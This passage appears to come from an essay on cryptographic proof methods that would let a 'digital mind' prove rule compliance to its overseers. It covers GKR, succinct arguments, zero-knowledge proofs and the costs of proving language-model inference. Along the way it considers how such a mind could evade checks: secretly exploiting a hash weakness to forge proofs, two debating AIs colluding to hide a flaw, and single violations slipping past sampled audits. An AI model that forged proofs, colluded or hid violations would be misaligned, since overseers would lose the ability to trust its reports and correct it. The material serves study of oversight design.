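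When a layer has many gates, the prover and verifier use sumcheck to add up the gates' contributions. The honest prover sums over the gates in a layer, not over every possible input to the program, so it can finish in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and d layers, the verifier runs in time n times a polynomial in d and log S. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

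GKR produces execution proofs, so it can establish a property only if the prover runs a program that decides the property, as in iSMC.

Two other restrictions matter for digital minds. First, the verifier needs a short description of the circuit, and the billions of numbers in a trained neural network generally don't have one. The verifier can treat those numbers as inputs, but then it has to read them all. Or it can process the circuit in advance and keep a short summary, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that each summary is safe for only one proof. Second, the verifier's work grows with the number of layers in the circuit. A single pass through a neural network has relatively few layers, but an agent that runs the network a million times, using each output in the next run, produces a circuit with at least a million.

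Neural networks also usually compute with rounded decimals, whereas GKR requires exact arithmetic. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the protocol to approximate calculations. Its verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within a small distance of the exact answer, and almost always rejects an output beyond a larger distance. The main difficulty was in the step where GKR merges two claims about a layer into one claim at a random point on a line. The new protocol's error bounds hold only at points whose coordinates are complex numbers of absolute value 1, and most points on such a line don't meet this condition. Das and colleagues therefore merge the claims in a different way, which keeps every test point where the bounds hold. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error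 in the output stays detectable at every layer.

### Committing to the proof

Kilian showed in 1992 how to use a PCP without storing it, and the method has no trouble with deep computations. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, for example of 256 bits. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. The protocol is:

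1. The prover divides the encoded proof into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash remains. This structure is a hash tree, and the last hash is its root. The prover sends the root as a commitment to the whole proof.
2. The verifier sends random positions.
3. The prover reveals the blocks at those positions, along with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root.
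4. The verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches, then tests the blocks as the PCP requires.

A prover would need to find a hash collision to change a block after learning which positions will be checked. For a proof of about a trillion blocks, revealing one block takes 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

Micali removed the interaction with the Fiat-Shamir transform. The prover hashes the root, usually together with the claim, and uses the result in place of the verifier's coin tosses. Anyone can later recompute the positions and check the proof, so a digital mind could publish a single short proof for all overseers.

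The transform also lets a dishonest prover test false proofs in private. It can alter a false proof slightly, compute the new root, and see whether the resulting positions miss the errors. If a false proof passes with probability 2^-20, about a million attempts should be enough. Interaction prevents this because the verifier sees each failure and can refuse to continue. Non-interactive proofs therefore need a much smaller chance of error per attempt, such as 2^-128.

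Micali's security argument also assumes a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns an independent random string for each new input. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the plausibility of replacing the random oracle with any explicit function "highly questionable". This doubt is separate from attacks on particular protocols and applies even to a perfect implementation.

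### A prover stronger than its checker

Computer scientists call short proofs of this kind succinct arguments. They say "argument" instead of "proof" because the soundness is computational, meaning that it holds only against provers with limited computing power. In GKR, the verifier accepts a false claim only if it happens to pick one of a few unlucky challenges, and a more intelligent prover cannot increase their number. In a succinct argument, convincing proofs of false claims may exist. Hash collisions certainly exist, because there are far more long strings than 256-bit hashes, and security depends on the prover being unable to find useful ones.

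Raw speed is unlikely to be enough to forge a proof. Finding a collision in a good 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, or around ten trillion years at 10^18 attempts per second. The greater risk is that a mind finds a mathematical weakness in the hash function. Nobody has proved that collision-resistant hash functions exist, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. People trust these functions largely because researchers have failed to break them, which is weaker evidence that a mind much better at mathematics would also fail. A mind that found a weakness would have a reason to keep it secret, and its forged proofs could pass every check that genuine ones do.

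An overseer worried about this could use GKR, which relies only on the unpredictability of the overseer's own coin flips. But the work grows with the depth of the computation, the overseer has to take part in every proof, and the record of the exchange won't necessarily convince anyone else, because the overseer could have told the prover the challenges in advance. Using Kilian's protocol interactively is a compromise that prevents the prover from practicing in private but still relies on the hash function.

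### Why human judgement is hard to delegate

A rule may contain a term that nobody has managed to define, such as "fair" or "deceptive", and leave it to a human judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, every passage of which people would have to judge. Computer scientists model the judge as an oracle, a black box that a program can query without knowing how it works. An oracle can also be an outside database. GKR can't handle these queries directly, because it requires every step to be an addition or a multiplication, and nobody has a formula made of those steps for a person's judgement.

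Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and a human judge must consider every clause fair for the contract to comply. If one clause is unfair, the prover can run the honest prover's program as if the judge would approve that clause, so it sends the same messages it would send for an entirely fair contract. The verifier can detect this only by asking the judge about that clause. If the unfair clause could be anywhere, a verifier who asks about ten clauses finds it with probability at most 1%, and a 50% chance requires at least 500 questions. These limits apply to any protocol that always accepts an honest prover.

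*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) uses a similar idea to prove a general theorem about random oracles. For any number of steps t, some t-step computations that query a random oracle have no argument in which the verifier makes substantially fewer than t queries. This holds even if the argument is interactive and only computationally sound. The proof is harder than the contract example because it has to work for a typical random oracle, not just for one chosen to make verification hard.

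The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every oracle, but it doesn't rule out methods that exploit some regularity in the computation or the oracle. Human judgement isn't random, since a judge's opinion of one clause may help to predict their opinion of the next.

### Two cases where one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues found efficient protocols for two such cases. In one, the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their simplest protocol for this case is an argument based on Kilian's:

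1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the judge with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the program, given these answers, would ask exactly these questions and accept.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the judge.
4. The verifier accepts if all the answers match.

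If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the sample misses every wrong answer with probability at most 13.5%. Otherwise, robustness guarantees that the output is still correct. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 questions, even if the computation involves a million.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer isn't very meaningful. But the assumption fails for close cases. If a contract passes when at least 900 of its 1,000 clauses are fair, changing a single answer can make a contract with exactly 900 fail.

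Rules that require every clause to pass are also a problem. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose 101 judges rate each of the 1,000 clauses, and every clause must win a majority. Changing 51 answers about one clause can reverse the result, so the computation tolerates at most 50 wrong answers out of 101,000. The protocol would then need 4,040 questions, whereas asking one judge about every clause would take 1,000.

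In the other case, the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the list of questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point, has the prover reveal the values of both polynomials there, and checks them with a single query to the oracle. If even one answer is wrong, the second polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so the check almost certainly fails.

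This suits databases better than human judges. A standard construction extends any database to a polynomial, but the random point usually matches no real entry, and the polynomial's value there depends on all the entries. Someone the overseer trusts has to compute that value. A human judge cannot answer a question that corresponds to no actual clause.

Chen and colleagues also give versions of the robust protocol that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. In the table, O omits constant factors and Õ also omits logarithmic factors.

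| Case | Oracle queries by the verifier | Chance of accepting a false claim | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on earlier answers | O(σ/ε) | 2^-σ | Any prover |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers through d levels | Õ(σd/ε) | 2^-σ | Any prover |
| Robust, using a hash tree | 2/ε | At most 1/2 | Provers with limited computing power |
| Low-degree polynomial | 1 | Negligible | Provers with limited computing power |

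The versions that are sound against any prover replace the hash tree with a proof of proximity, an interactive proof that rejects only lists far from every acceptable one. They need more communication, and the amount grows with the depth of the computation and the number of wrong answers they tolerate. The one-query protocol also relies on the difficulty of SIS, a problem about finding short vectors in lattices, so it may be a poor choice against a mind that is very good at mathematics.

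All of these protocols require the verifier to know exactly which computation the prover should run. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that nobody can specify that exactly, and which realistic tasks are robust enough.

### How debate differs

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, uses two provers that make opposing claims. Unlike the separated provers in MIP, they can see and challenge each other's statements.

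Debate can handle the contract with one unfair clause, because the opposing prover can point to the clause and the verifier then needs to ask the judge only one question. The computation doesn't have to be robust, and the oracle needs no algebraic structure. But debate assumes that the provers are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, assumptions that Chen and colleagues say may be unrealistic. If two digital minds both benefit from hiding the clause, neither will point it out. Even a truthful debater may fail to find the flaw in a long argument that its opponent has deliberately made hard to follow.

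## Theorems on zero-knowledge proofs

The protocols above can expose parts of the prover's work. In Kilian's protocol, the prover opens blocks of its encoded proof, which might contain pieces of a digital mind's memory. In sumcheck, the prover sends totals that the verifier could not have calculated alone. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A digital mind could use one to prove that it follows a rule without revealing how the mind works.

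### Simulation

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined zero knowledge in the same paper as interactive proofs. They reasoned that a verifier learns nothing from a conversation it could have written by itself. A simulator is a polynomial-time program that takes only the claim and writes a record of a conversation. A protocol is zero-knowledge if every polynomial-time strategy a verifier might follow has a simulator whose records, when the claim is true, no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, gives the intuition that you can't learn anything by talking to someone if you already know everything they will say.

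The definition covers every verifier strategy because the verifier may cheat too. In the earlier protocol for telling two graphs apart, a verifier that follows the rules already knows which graph it shuffled, so it could write the prover's answers itself. But a dishonest verifier could send the prover a graph from elsewhere and learn which of the two original graphs it matches. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson prevent this by having the verifier first prove that it knows the answer.

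### The three-colouring protocol

Some maps can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Goldreich and colleagues showed how a prover who knows a colouring can convince a verifier that it exists without revealing it. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* describes the protocol as a game with a covered map. The digital version uses commitments as the covers. In each round:

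1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, for example by turning everything red blue and everything blue red. It then commits to the colour of each region separately.
2. The verifier picks a border at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two regions on either side of that border.
4. The verifier rejects if the colours match or if an opening doesn't fit its commitment.

Each commitment includes a random string, since otherwise the verifier could try all three colours and see which one fits.

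An honest prover always passes. If the map has no valid three-colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, whatever the prover commits to. With m borders, the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/m per round, so the prover survives k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^k. For example, Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so three colours aren't enough for them. A cheating prover can colour them so that only one of the six borders has matching colours, and the verifier then catches the prover with probability 1/6 per round.

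| Borders | Chance of catching a cheat in one round | Rounds needed to leave a cheat less than a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | at least 16.7% | 76 |
| 100 | at least 1% | 1,375 |
| 1,000,000 | at least 0.0001% | about 13.8 million |

The simulator doesn't know a colouring, so it guesses which border the verifier will pick. It gives the two regions there different random colours, colours the rest arbitrarily, commits to everything, and runs the verifier's strategy to see which border it picks. If the guess was right, the simulator keeps the round. Otherwise it discards the round and tries again. It guesses right about once in m attempts. In a real round, the random swap makes all six ordered pairs of different colours equally likely, so the opened regions look the same as in the simulation. The simulator's unopened commitments contain arbitrary colours, but the verifier can't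 tell as long as the commitments hide their contents.

A real prover can't cheat this way because it must commit before it learns which border the verifier has picked. The conversation therefore convinces the verifier who takes part, but a record of it convinces nobody else, since anyone could have made the record with the simulator.

### From a colouring to a program

A mechanical procedure translates any claim in NP into a map. It turns a certificate for the claim into a valid colouring of the map, and it turns a false claim into a map with no valid colouring. Every claim in NP therefore has a zero-knowledge proof.

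For an execution proof, a digital mind could commit to its program once. After each run, it would prove that some program matches the commitment and that a trace of at most N steps follows that program and satisfies the compliance predicate. The program and the trace take the place of the colouring. If the trace contained a wrong step, two neighbouring regions somewhere on the map would have to share a colour.

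Practical systems check equations instead of maps. *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes an encoder that turns a public program, a limit on its number of steps and a private input into a system of constraints that the encoded input satisfies. The prover can also hide the program by treating it as part of the private input to a public interpreter.

For a property proof, the hidden certificate can be an ordinary proof. An example is the claim "I know a proof in T, at most N characters long, that the program under this commitment never pays more than $100". Anyone who had the proof could check it line by line, so the claim is in NP if N isn't too large. A mind with a proof of manageable length can therefore prove the claim while hiding both its program and the proof, but this doesn't help a compliant mind that has no such proof.

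Impagliazzo and Yung, and separately Ben-Or and colleagues, extended the result to all of IP. In a protocol such as sumcheck, where the verifier sends only random numbers, the prover commits to each reply instead of sending it. At the end, the prover proves in zero knowledge that the hidden replies would have made the verifier accept. This claim is in NP, with the replies as its certificate.

These theorems assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They are enough to build commitments. As with collision-resistant hash functions, nobody has proved that they exist. The assumption is hard to avoid. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) derives one-way functions even from some protocols whose errors are too large for ordinary use.

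No commitment can be secure for both parties against unlimited computing power, because a powerful enough verifier can find the opening if there is only one, and a powerful enough prover can switch between openings if there are several. An overseer facing a much more capable mind should insist on commitments with only one opening, because the mind's abilities then don't help it cheat. The mind bears the risk instead, since an overseer who keeps the record may be able to open the commitments years later.

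### Proving properties of hidden programs

Researchers have built zero-knowledge systems for several kinds of proof that a program has a given property. Many rely on the fact that a program is safe if no assignment of values satisfies both a formula describing its runs and a formula describing a violation of the safety rule.

For the household robot, let c mean that the module continues, and a mean that someone has asked it to stop without a supervisor approving otherwise. The module's program guarantees "not c or not a", while a violation needs both c and a. The resolution rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and joins what is left:

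1. From "not c or not a" and "c", derive "not a".
2. From "not a" and "a", derive the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

So no run breaks the rule. In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022) let a prover show that every step of such a derivation is valid without revealing the steps. They used this method on formulas from standard verification tests, including some for Linux device drivers. In *ZKSMT*, Luick, Kolesar and colleagues extend the approach to richer formulas, such as those with whole-number arithmetic, which would suit a refund limit.

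Luo and colleagues can also hide the formula, but they don't prove that a hidden formula describes the prover's program. A dishonest prover could therefore add two contradictory clauses to the part meant to describe the program, making the formula unsatisfiable whatever the program did. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) close this gap for computer circuits in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*. They split the formula into a secret part for the design and a public part for the specification, and add checks that stop the prover from forging the secret part. A seller can then prove, before handing over a hidden circuit, that it does exactly what the buyer ordered.

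Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, deal with rules about time, including liveness rules. One of their examples is a program that sends a request to connect and must not wait forever for the reply. The prover publishes a ranking function, which gives each possible state a whole number or infinity. Three conditions are enough:

- Every starting state has a finite number.
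- No step raises a finite number.
- Every step spent waiting lowers it.

A whole number can't keep decreasing forever, so the waiting must end. In the simpler of the two schemes, both parties list every possible step that would break these conditions, and the prover shows that the hidden program contains none of them. The scheme needs a trusted setup based on a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so a digital mind must not run the setup.

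Berrang and colleagues acknowledge that some compliant systems may have no ranking function of the required form. Their examples, such as connection protocols and a scheduler, are also small, and none resembles a mind.

Some systems go beyond claims with short certificates. *Towards Practical Zero‑Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is", like the claim that a supervisor can always stop the robot. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Kolesar, Ali and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that two hidden text patterns match exactly the same strings. This is useful because equivalent patterns can differ greatly in speed, and in 2019 one slow pattern caused a 27-minute outage at the internet company Cloudflare.

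### What still leaks

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a claim is true, but the claim itself can disclose a lot. Shen and colleagues prove that a hidden circuit matches a public specification, so the verifier knows what the circuit will output for every input, though not how it is designed. A digital mind that proved itself equivalent to a public specification would likewise disclose how it would respond to every input.

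Even when the claim is narrow, a verifier who accepts a zero-knowledge proof learns that the claim is true. If the rule is "never plan to leave your employer", the verifier learns a fact about the mind's plans. It is a separate question whether demanding the proof would wrong the mind even if the proof revealed nothing.

Practical systems also publish some facts about size, because hiding them costs time:

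| Claim | What stays hidden | What the verifier learns besides the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No assignment satisfies a formula | The derivation | Its number of steps and the size of its largest clause |
| A circuit matches a specification | The design | The number of clauses, the largest clause and the total length, which together reveal the number of gates |
| Two text patterns are equivalent | Both patterns and the proof | The size of the alphabet, the sizes of the proof's tables and the kinds of rule it may use |
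| A system obeys a rule about time | Its starting states and steps | All its conceivable states and the ranking function |

A reader can learn a lot about a program from its ranking function. In the connection example, the function assigns infinity to waiting after three attempts. Every state the program can reach must have a finite number, so a reader can infer that the program gives up by then. Berrang and colleagues warn that a specification or ranking function could even determine the whole system, and they leave open how to prevent this systematically.

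Padding reduces some of these leaks. Kolesar and colleagues make every row of a table the same length and hide which rule each step uses. Their default settings made checking 35% slower at the median than a version that leaks more. A mind could pad all its traces to the same number of steps, so that an overseer couldn't tell how long it had thought about a question. The time it took to produce the proof might still reveal this.

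Several harmless answers can add up to a serious leak. Suppose a mind's confidential memory is in one of 2^20 (1,048,576) states. The overseer numbers the states in binary and demands a proof of the value of each digit in turn. Each proof is zero-knowledge and reveals only one digit, but all twenty together identify the state.

Ordinary rules usually reveal much less. If 99% of the remaining states satisfy each rule, twenty accepted proofs still leave about 858,000 possibilities. The amount of information depends on how evenly a predicate divides the states, so an overseer who wanted a secret could present well-chosen predicates as rules of conduct. To prevent this, the mind would need limits on which questions the overseer may ask and how many, since better cryptography would not help.

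The three-colouring simulator may take too long when a mind answers many overseers at once. It works by discarding rounds and trying again, and if a dishonest verifier interleaves many conversations, restarting one can disrupt the others. Dwork, Naor and Sahai began the study of protocols that stay zero-knowledge in this setting, which would matter for a mind with many copies.

### Why one message is not enough

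Goldreich and Oren proved in 1994 that a zero-knowledge proof can't be a single message that anyone could check and no prover could forge, which is what an overseer would ideally receive. The only exceptions are claims that the verifier could already decide alone.

Suppose a zero-knowledge proof consisted of a single message from the prover. Its simulator could produce an acceptable message for any true claim without being given a proof of the claim. If the claim were false, soundness means the verifier would almost certainly reject the simulator's message. The verifier could therefore decide whether any claim is true without a prover, by running the simulator and checking the result. The three-colouring protocol avoids this because its simulator works only by discarding rounds, which nobody can do in a live conversation.

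Perfect soundness, under which the verifier never accepts a false claim, is impossible for the same reason. Ilango points out that a perfectly sound verifier would remain sound even if its coin tosses were all fixed at 0. The prover would then know the tosses in advance and could send the whole conversation as one message.

Existing one-message proofs get around the theorem by using a random oracle or a setup, such as a random string that both parties trust. They also accept some chance of error. Perfect soundness would remove that chance, leaving no false proof for a very capable mind to find.

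### Effectively zero-knowledge proofs

Ilango achieved one message, no setup and perfect soundness by weakening the definition of zero knowledge. The new definition requires only that nobody can feasibly prove that no simulator exists, whereas the standard one requires a simulator to exist. Quanta Magazine compares this to a lock that is not secure but that no one can prove insecure. Breaking the lock would prove it insecure, so no one can break it.

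The construction starts with a formal theory, such as T, and a series of formulas ψ, one for each size λ. No assignment satisfies any of them, but every proof of this in T is longer than any fixed polynomial in λ. Let φ be a formula whose satisfying assignment is the mind's secret certificate of compliance. The protocol is:

1. The prover sends a proof that "φ or ψ is satisfiable", using its certificate for φ.
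2. The verifier checks the proof. Since ψ is not satisfiable, φ must be.

The proof in the first step has to be witness-indistinguishable, which means that if a claim has two certificates, nobody can feasibly tell which one the prover used. Cryptographers can build such proofs with one message and perfect soundness, under standard assumptions.

If ψ had a satisfying assignment, anyone who knew it could act as a simulator, producing proofs that look just like the mind's without knowing anything about φ. A proof that there is no simulator would therefore also prove that ψ is unsatisfiable, and T has no proof of that short enough to write down.

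Now suppose someone writes a program to extract the mind's certificate from its message. Suppose also that T has a short proof that this attack would fail if there were a simulator. If the attack succeeded, that proof and a record of the attack would together form a short proof that there is no simulator. No such short proof exists, so the attack can't succeed.

Incompleteness, which prevented the mind that searches T for a contradiction from proving its compliance, here protects the prover. For set theory, Ilango suggests a formula ψ that is satisfiable only if T₁, which is T plus the axiom that T is consistent, has a proof of a contradiction at most λ characters long. T can settle whether ψ is satisfiable by checking every possibility, but Ilango conjectures that every proof in T that ψ is unsatisfiable is far too long to write down. T₁ is needed because Pudlák showed that T has short proofs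 that T itself has no short contradictions. The overseer has to believe that T₁ is consistent, as anyone who thinks everything provable in T is true already does.

Ilango's theorem depends on two main unproven assumptions. One is that suitable witness-indistinguishable proofs exist. The other is a 1989 conjecture by Krajíček and Pudlák that no proof system is optimal, meaning that for any system, some other system has much shorter proofs of some true statements. Proving the conjecture would show that P does not equal NP.

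The prover gives up some of what ordinary zero knowledge offers:

- There is in fact no simulator, so the guarantee no longer covers everything the verifier might learn. It covers only failures of secrecy that a test can detect, such as recovering the certificate, and only if the chosen theory can prove that a simulator would rule them out.
- The construction may have to change with the kind of secrecy the prover wants. A single version that covers every testable kind is probably impossible.
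- The verifier can pass the proof on.

In *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography*, Ilango told Scientific American that a system which is insecure but impossible to prove insecure is "basically secure for all practical purposes". That is reasonable for protecting a certificate, but the ability to pass on proofs could matter a great deal to a digital mind. A three-colouring conversation leaves an overseer with only a record that anyone could have faked, whereas an overseer who receives one of Ilango's proofs can show it to anyone, even if the mind supplied it in confidence.

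## Measurements of what proving costs

Theorems about provers and verifiers usually leave out constant factors, so a protocol whose prover is efficient in theory can still be too slow to use. Measurements of working systems include these factors. Property proofs and execution proofs require very different amounts of computing resources.

### Certifying a model checker's answers

iSMC, the model checker by Czerner and colleagues, produces property proofs. It handles finite systems whose states consist of yes-or-no variables, such as digital circuits and simple protocols. The properties can involve time and possibility, as in "from every state the robot can reach, it can still get back to its charging dock".

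Suppose the question is whether a robot can ever reach a forbidden state. A solver can work backwards:

1. Start with the set of forbidden states.
2. Add every state from which one step leads into the set.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.
4. Check whether the set contains a starting state.

The solver stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compressed flowchart for testing whether a state belongs to the set. A single operation can therefore combine sets of billions of states. The solver's trace lists these operations, along with assertions such as "the third round added nothing" and "no starting state is in the set". iSMC turns each operation into a circuit gate, and each assertion into a claim about whether two gates compute the same formula.

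The verifier tests each claim by comparing the two formulas' polynomials at a random point. The prover could lie about the values at that point, so the two parties then work back through the circuit, much as in GKR, until only claims about single variables remain.

iSMC's prover avoids sumcheck's exponentially long sums because the solver's diagrams already encode the polynomials that the verifier asks about. In the experiments, proving took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving, while the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. A larger prime or a second run would reduce the error bound of 2.54 × 10^-7 further.

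The largest slowdown comes from the solver, which took on average 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker that doesn't certify its answers in this way. If proving then adds 1 to 2.8 times the solver's running time, a certified answer takes roughly 12 to 22 times as much computing as an uncertified one. An overseer would need to do this computing once per property, not every time the system runs.

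These figures come from systems that iSMC could solve within 15 minutes. In the worst case, the trace grows exponentially with the size of the system, and the verifier has to read all of it. Decision diagrams also become enormous for some ordinary operations, including multiplication. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications, so they need other methods.

### Verifying neural networks

Researchers compare those methods in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which ranked 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In a typical problem, the tool has to determine whether the network gives a different label to any image within a small distance of one it classifies correctly.

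The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the values each part of the network can take, given the permitted inputs. If the bounds on the output are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem into cases and calculates bounds for each. This can prove a property without testing every input, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). That is large for formal verification, but some language models have thousands of times as many. The properties being verified are also much narrower than rules of conduct. A property such as "no slight change to this photograph alters its label" applies only to images close to that photograph, while a rule such as "never help anyone open the safe" applies to every conversation.

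The competition's organizers check an answer of "violated" by running the network on the tool's counterexample, but they require no comparable certificate for "holds". When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, or the organizers accept that the property holds. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, which discourages guessing. But an overseer needs evidence for "holds" most of all, and under these rules would have to trust the tool or run it independently.

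Another difficulty is that many tools model networks as using exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results, so an input very close to the limit may behave differently from what the tool proved. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on counterexamples because, under the earlier ones, both "holds" and "violated" could count as correct for the same problem. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

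### Proving what a language model computed

Execution proofs now work for much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves which text a language model produced from a given prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the company's FlashProve, which proves that a given response came from a model the provider has committed to. Language models process text in tokens, each a word or part of one.

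The table combines Solberg's measurements with the FlashProve measurements that Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Both systems ran on a single graphics processor (GPU).

| | Sable, short text | Sable, long text | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Parameters | 32.5 billion | 32.5 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token |
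| Tokens in each text | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| Proving time per token | 23 ms | 24 ms | 9 ms |
| GPU memory | 37 GiB | 72 GiB | 80 GB card |
| Other memory | 101 GiB | 175 GiB | about 290 GB |
| Size of the proof | 135 MiB | 346 MiB | 19 MB |
| Checking time on one processor core or thread | 19 s | 40 s | 21 s |
| Proving time relative to plain running | 50 times | 41 times | 72 to 94 times |
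| Hides the model's parameters | No | No | Yes |

The overheads have different baselines. Sable's are relative to Solberg's own software for running the model. Relative to faster standard software, Sable's overhead for the short text is a factor of about 90. FlashProve gets its speed by processing 24 texts together. By default, each of its proofs checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token text, but a looser option checks every token of a reply. Sable's proof covers every token the model generates, including any random choices between likely tokens.

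A zkVM could in principle prove the same computations, since it accepts ordinary programs. But it would have to prove the execution of every processor instruction, including those that fetch and store numbers. Specialized systems can treat a whole matrix multiplication as one operation. A zkVM is better suited to the small programs around a model, such as one that compares a refund with a limit.

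Adding a simple compliance predicate should take very little extra work, because nearly all the work lies in proving what the network computed. When Solberg had Sable also prove that the model had chosen its tokens with the promised randomness, this added 304 table lookups to a proof that already contained more than 100 billion. Comparing a refund with $100 would be a similarly small addition.

Checking the shorter Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, while running the model on the same text takes 1.86 seconds on a GPU. An overseer with the parameters and a suitable GPU could therefore rerun the model faster than it could check the proof, and wouldn't need the mind to prove anything. The proof helps an overseer who lacks the hardware or isn't allowed to see the parameters. A digital mind would take on the large overhead of proving mainly to keep its parameters private, but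 Sable doesn't yet provide that privacy. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a model's parameters.

### Changing the model to suit the proof

A language model's arithmetic is rounded, so the result can depend on the order in which a GPU adds the numbers. A small difference can change one token and then every later token. Sable therefore proves the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and specifies every rounding step.

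On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, this version's preferred next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version chose a different token at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

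Losing a point or so on a test matters little for most software, but a digital mind might object to a conversion that changes its most likely next word one time in seven, even if its abilities are almost intact. It would also have to run as the converted version all the time, because the proof applies only to that version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that work with a model as it normally runs, including its rounded arithmetic and random choices. The mind could then skip the conversion, but the design is at an earlier stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

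### What these costs would mean for a mind

Solberg's overheads come from a task that is almost all reading, in which the model generates only the last 16 tokens. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. The proof takes about as long whether the model is reading or writing, so the relative overhead is much lower for a mind that spends its time generating thoughts.

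Solberg also tested Qwen3-32B, which generates 26.6 tokens per second when it writes one text at a time, so 4,096 tokens take about 154 seconds. Proving a text of that length takes 122 seconds, so a second GPU could keep up with the mind. But when the first GPU generates 32 texts at once, it produces 412 tokens per second, and proving all of them would need about 12 more GPUs. If the task is mostly reading, proving takes 53 times as long as running the model.

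An overseer could reduce the computing needed by demanding proofs for only a random sample of steps. The next table counts every 4,096 tokens as one step and shows total computing as a multiple of the amount needed without proofs.

| Share of steps proved | One mind generating alone | 32 generating together | Mostly reading | Chance of checking a particular step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 13 | 54 | 100% |
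| 10% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1% |

If a mind with a fixed amount of hardware had to prove every step of the last of these workloads, it would have less than 2% of its computing power left for anything else. Proving a 1% sample of the steps is feasible for every workload. As with spot-checked proofs, the mind would have to commit to the record of each step before learning which steps the overseer had chosen.

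Sampling works against repeated violations. If a mind breaks a rule in 300 separate steps, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it breaks the rule in only one step, the sample misses it 99% of the time. For serious actions, the overseer could demand a proof before the action takes effect. With Qwen3-32B, proving and checking would take about two and a half minutes, which is acceptable for a large refund but too slow for a robot about to drop a pan.

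The prover can also save work by sampling within a single run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to every intermediate value and then opens only those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and each opening took far less. A full proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. But a few openings can easily miss a single altered value, and they reveal some of the model's parameters.

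If the overseer required only a proof about the mind's design, all the proving would happen before the mind ran. The mind could then run at full speed, and the overseer would need only some assurance that the running mind was the one in the proof. Committing to a model takes little enough compute to be practical for this purpose. FlashProve commits to its 400-billion-parameter model in 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers about 16 million requests. If a mind learned something new every day, a new commitment each day would use less than 3% of one GPU's time, although the proof about its design might no longer hold after the change.

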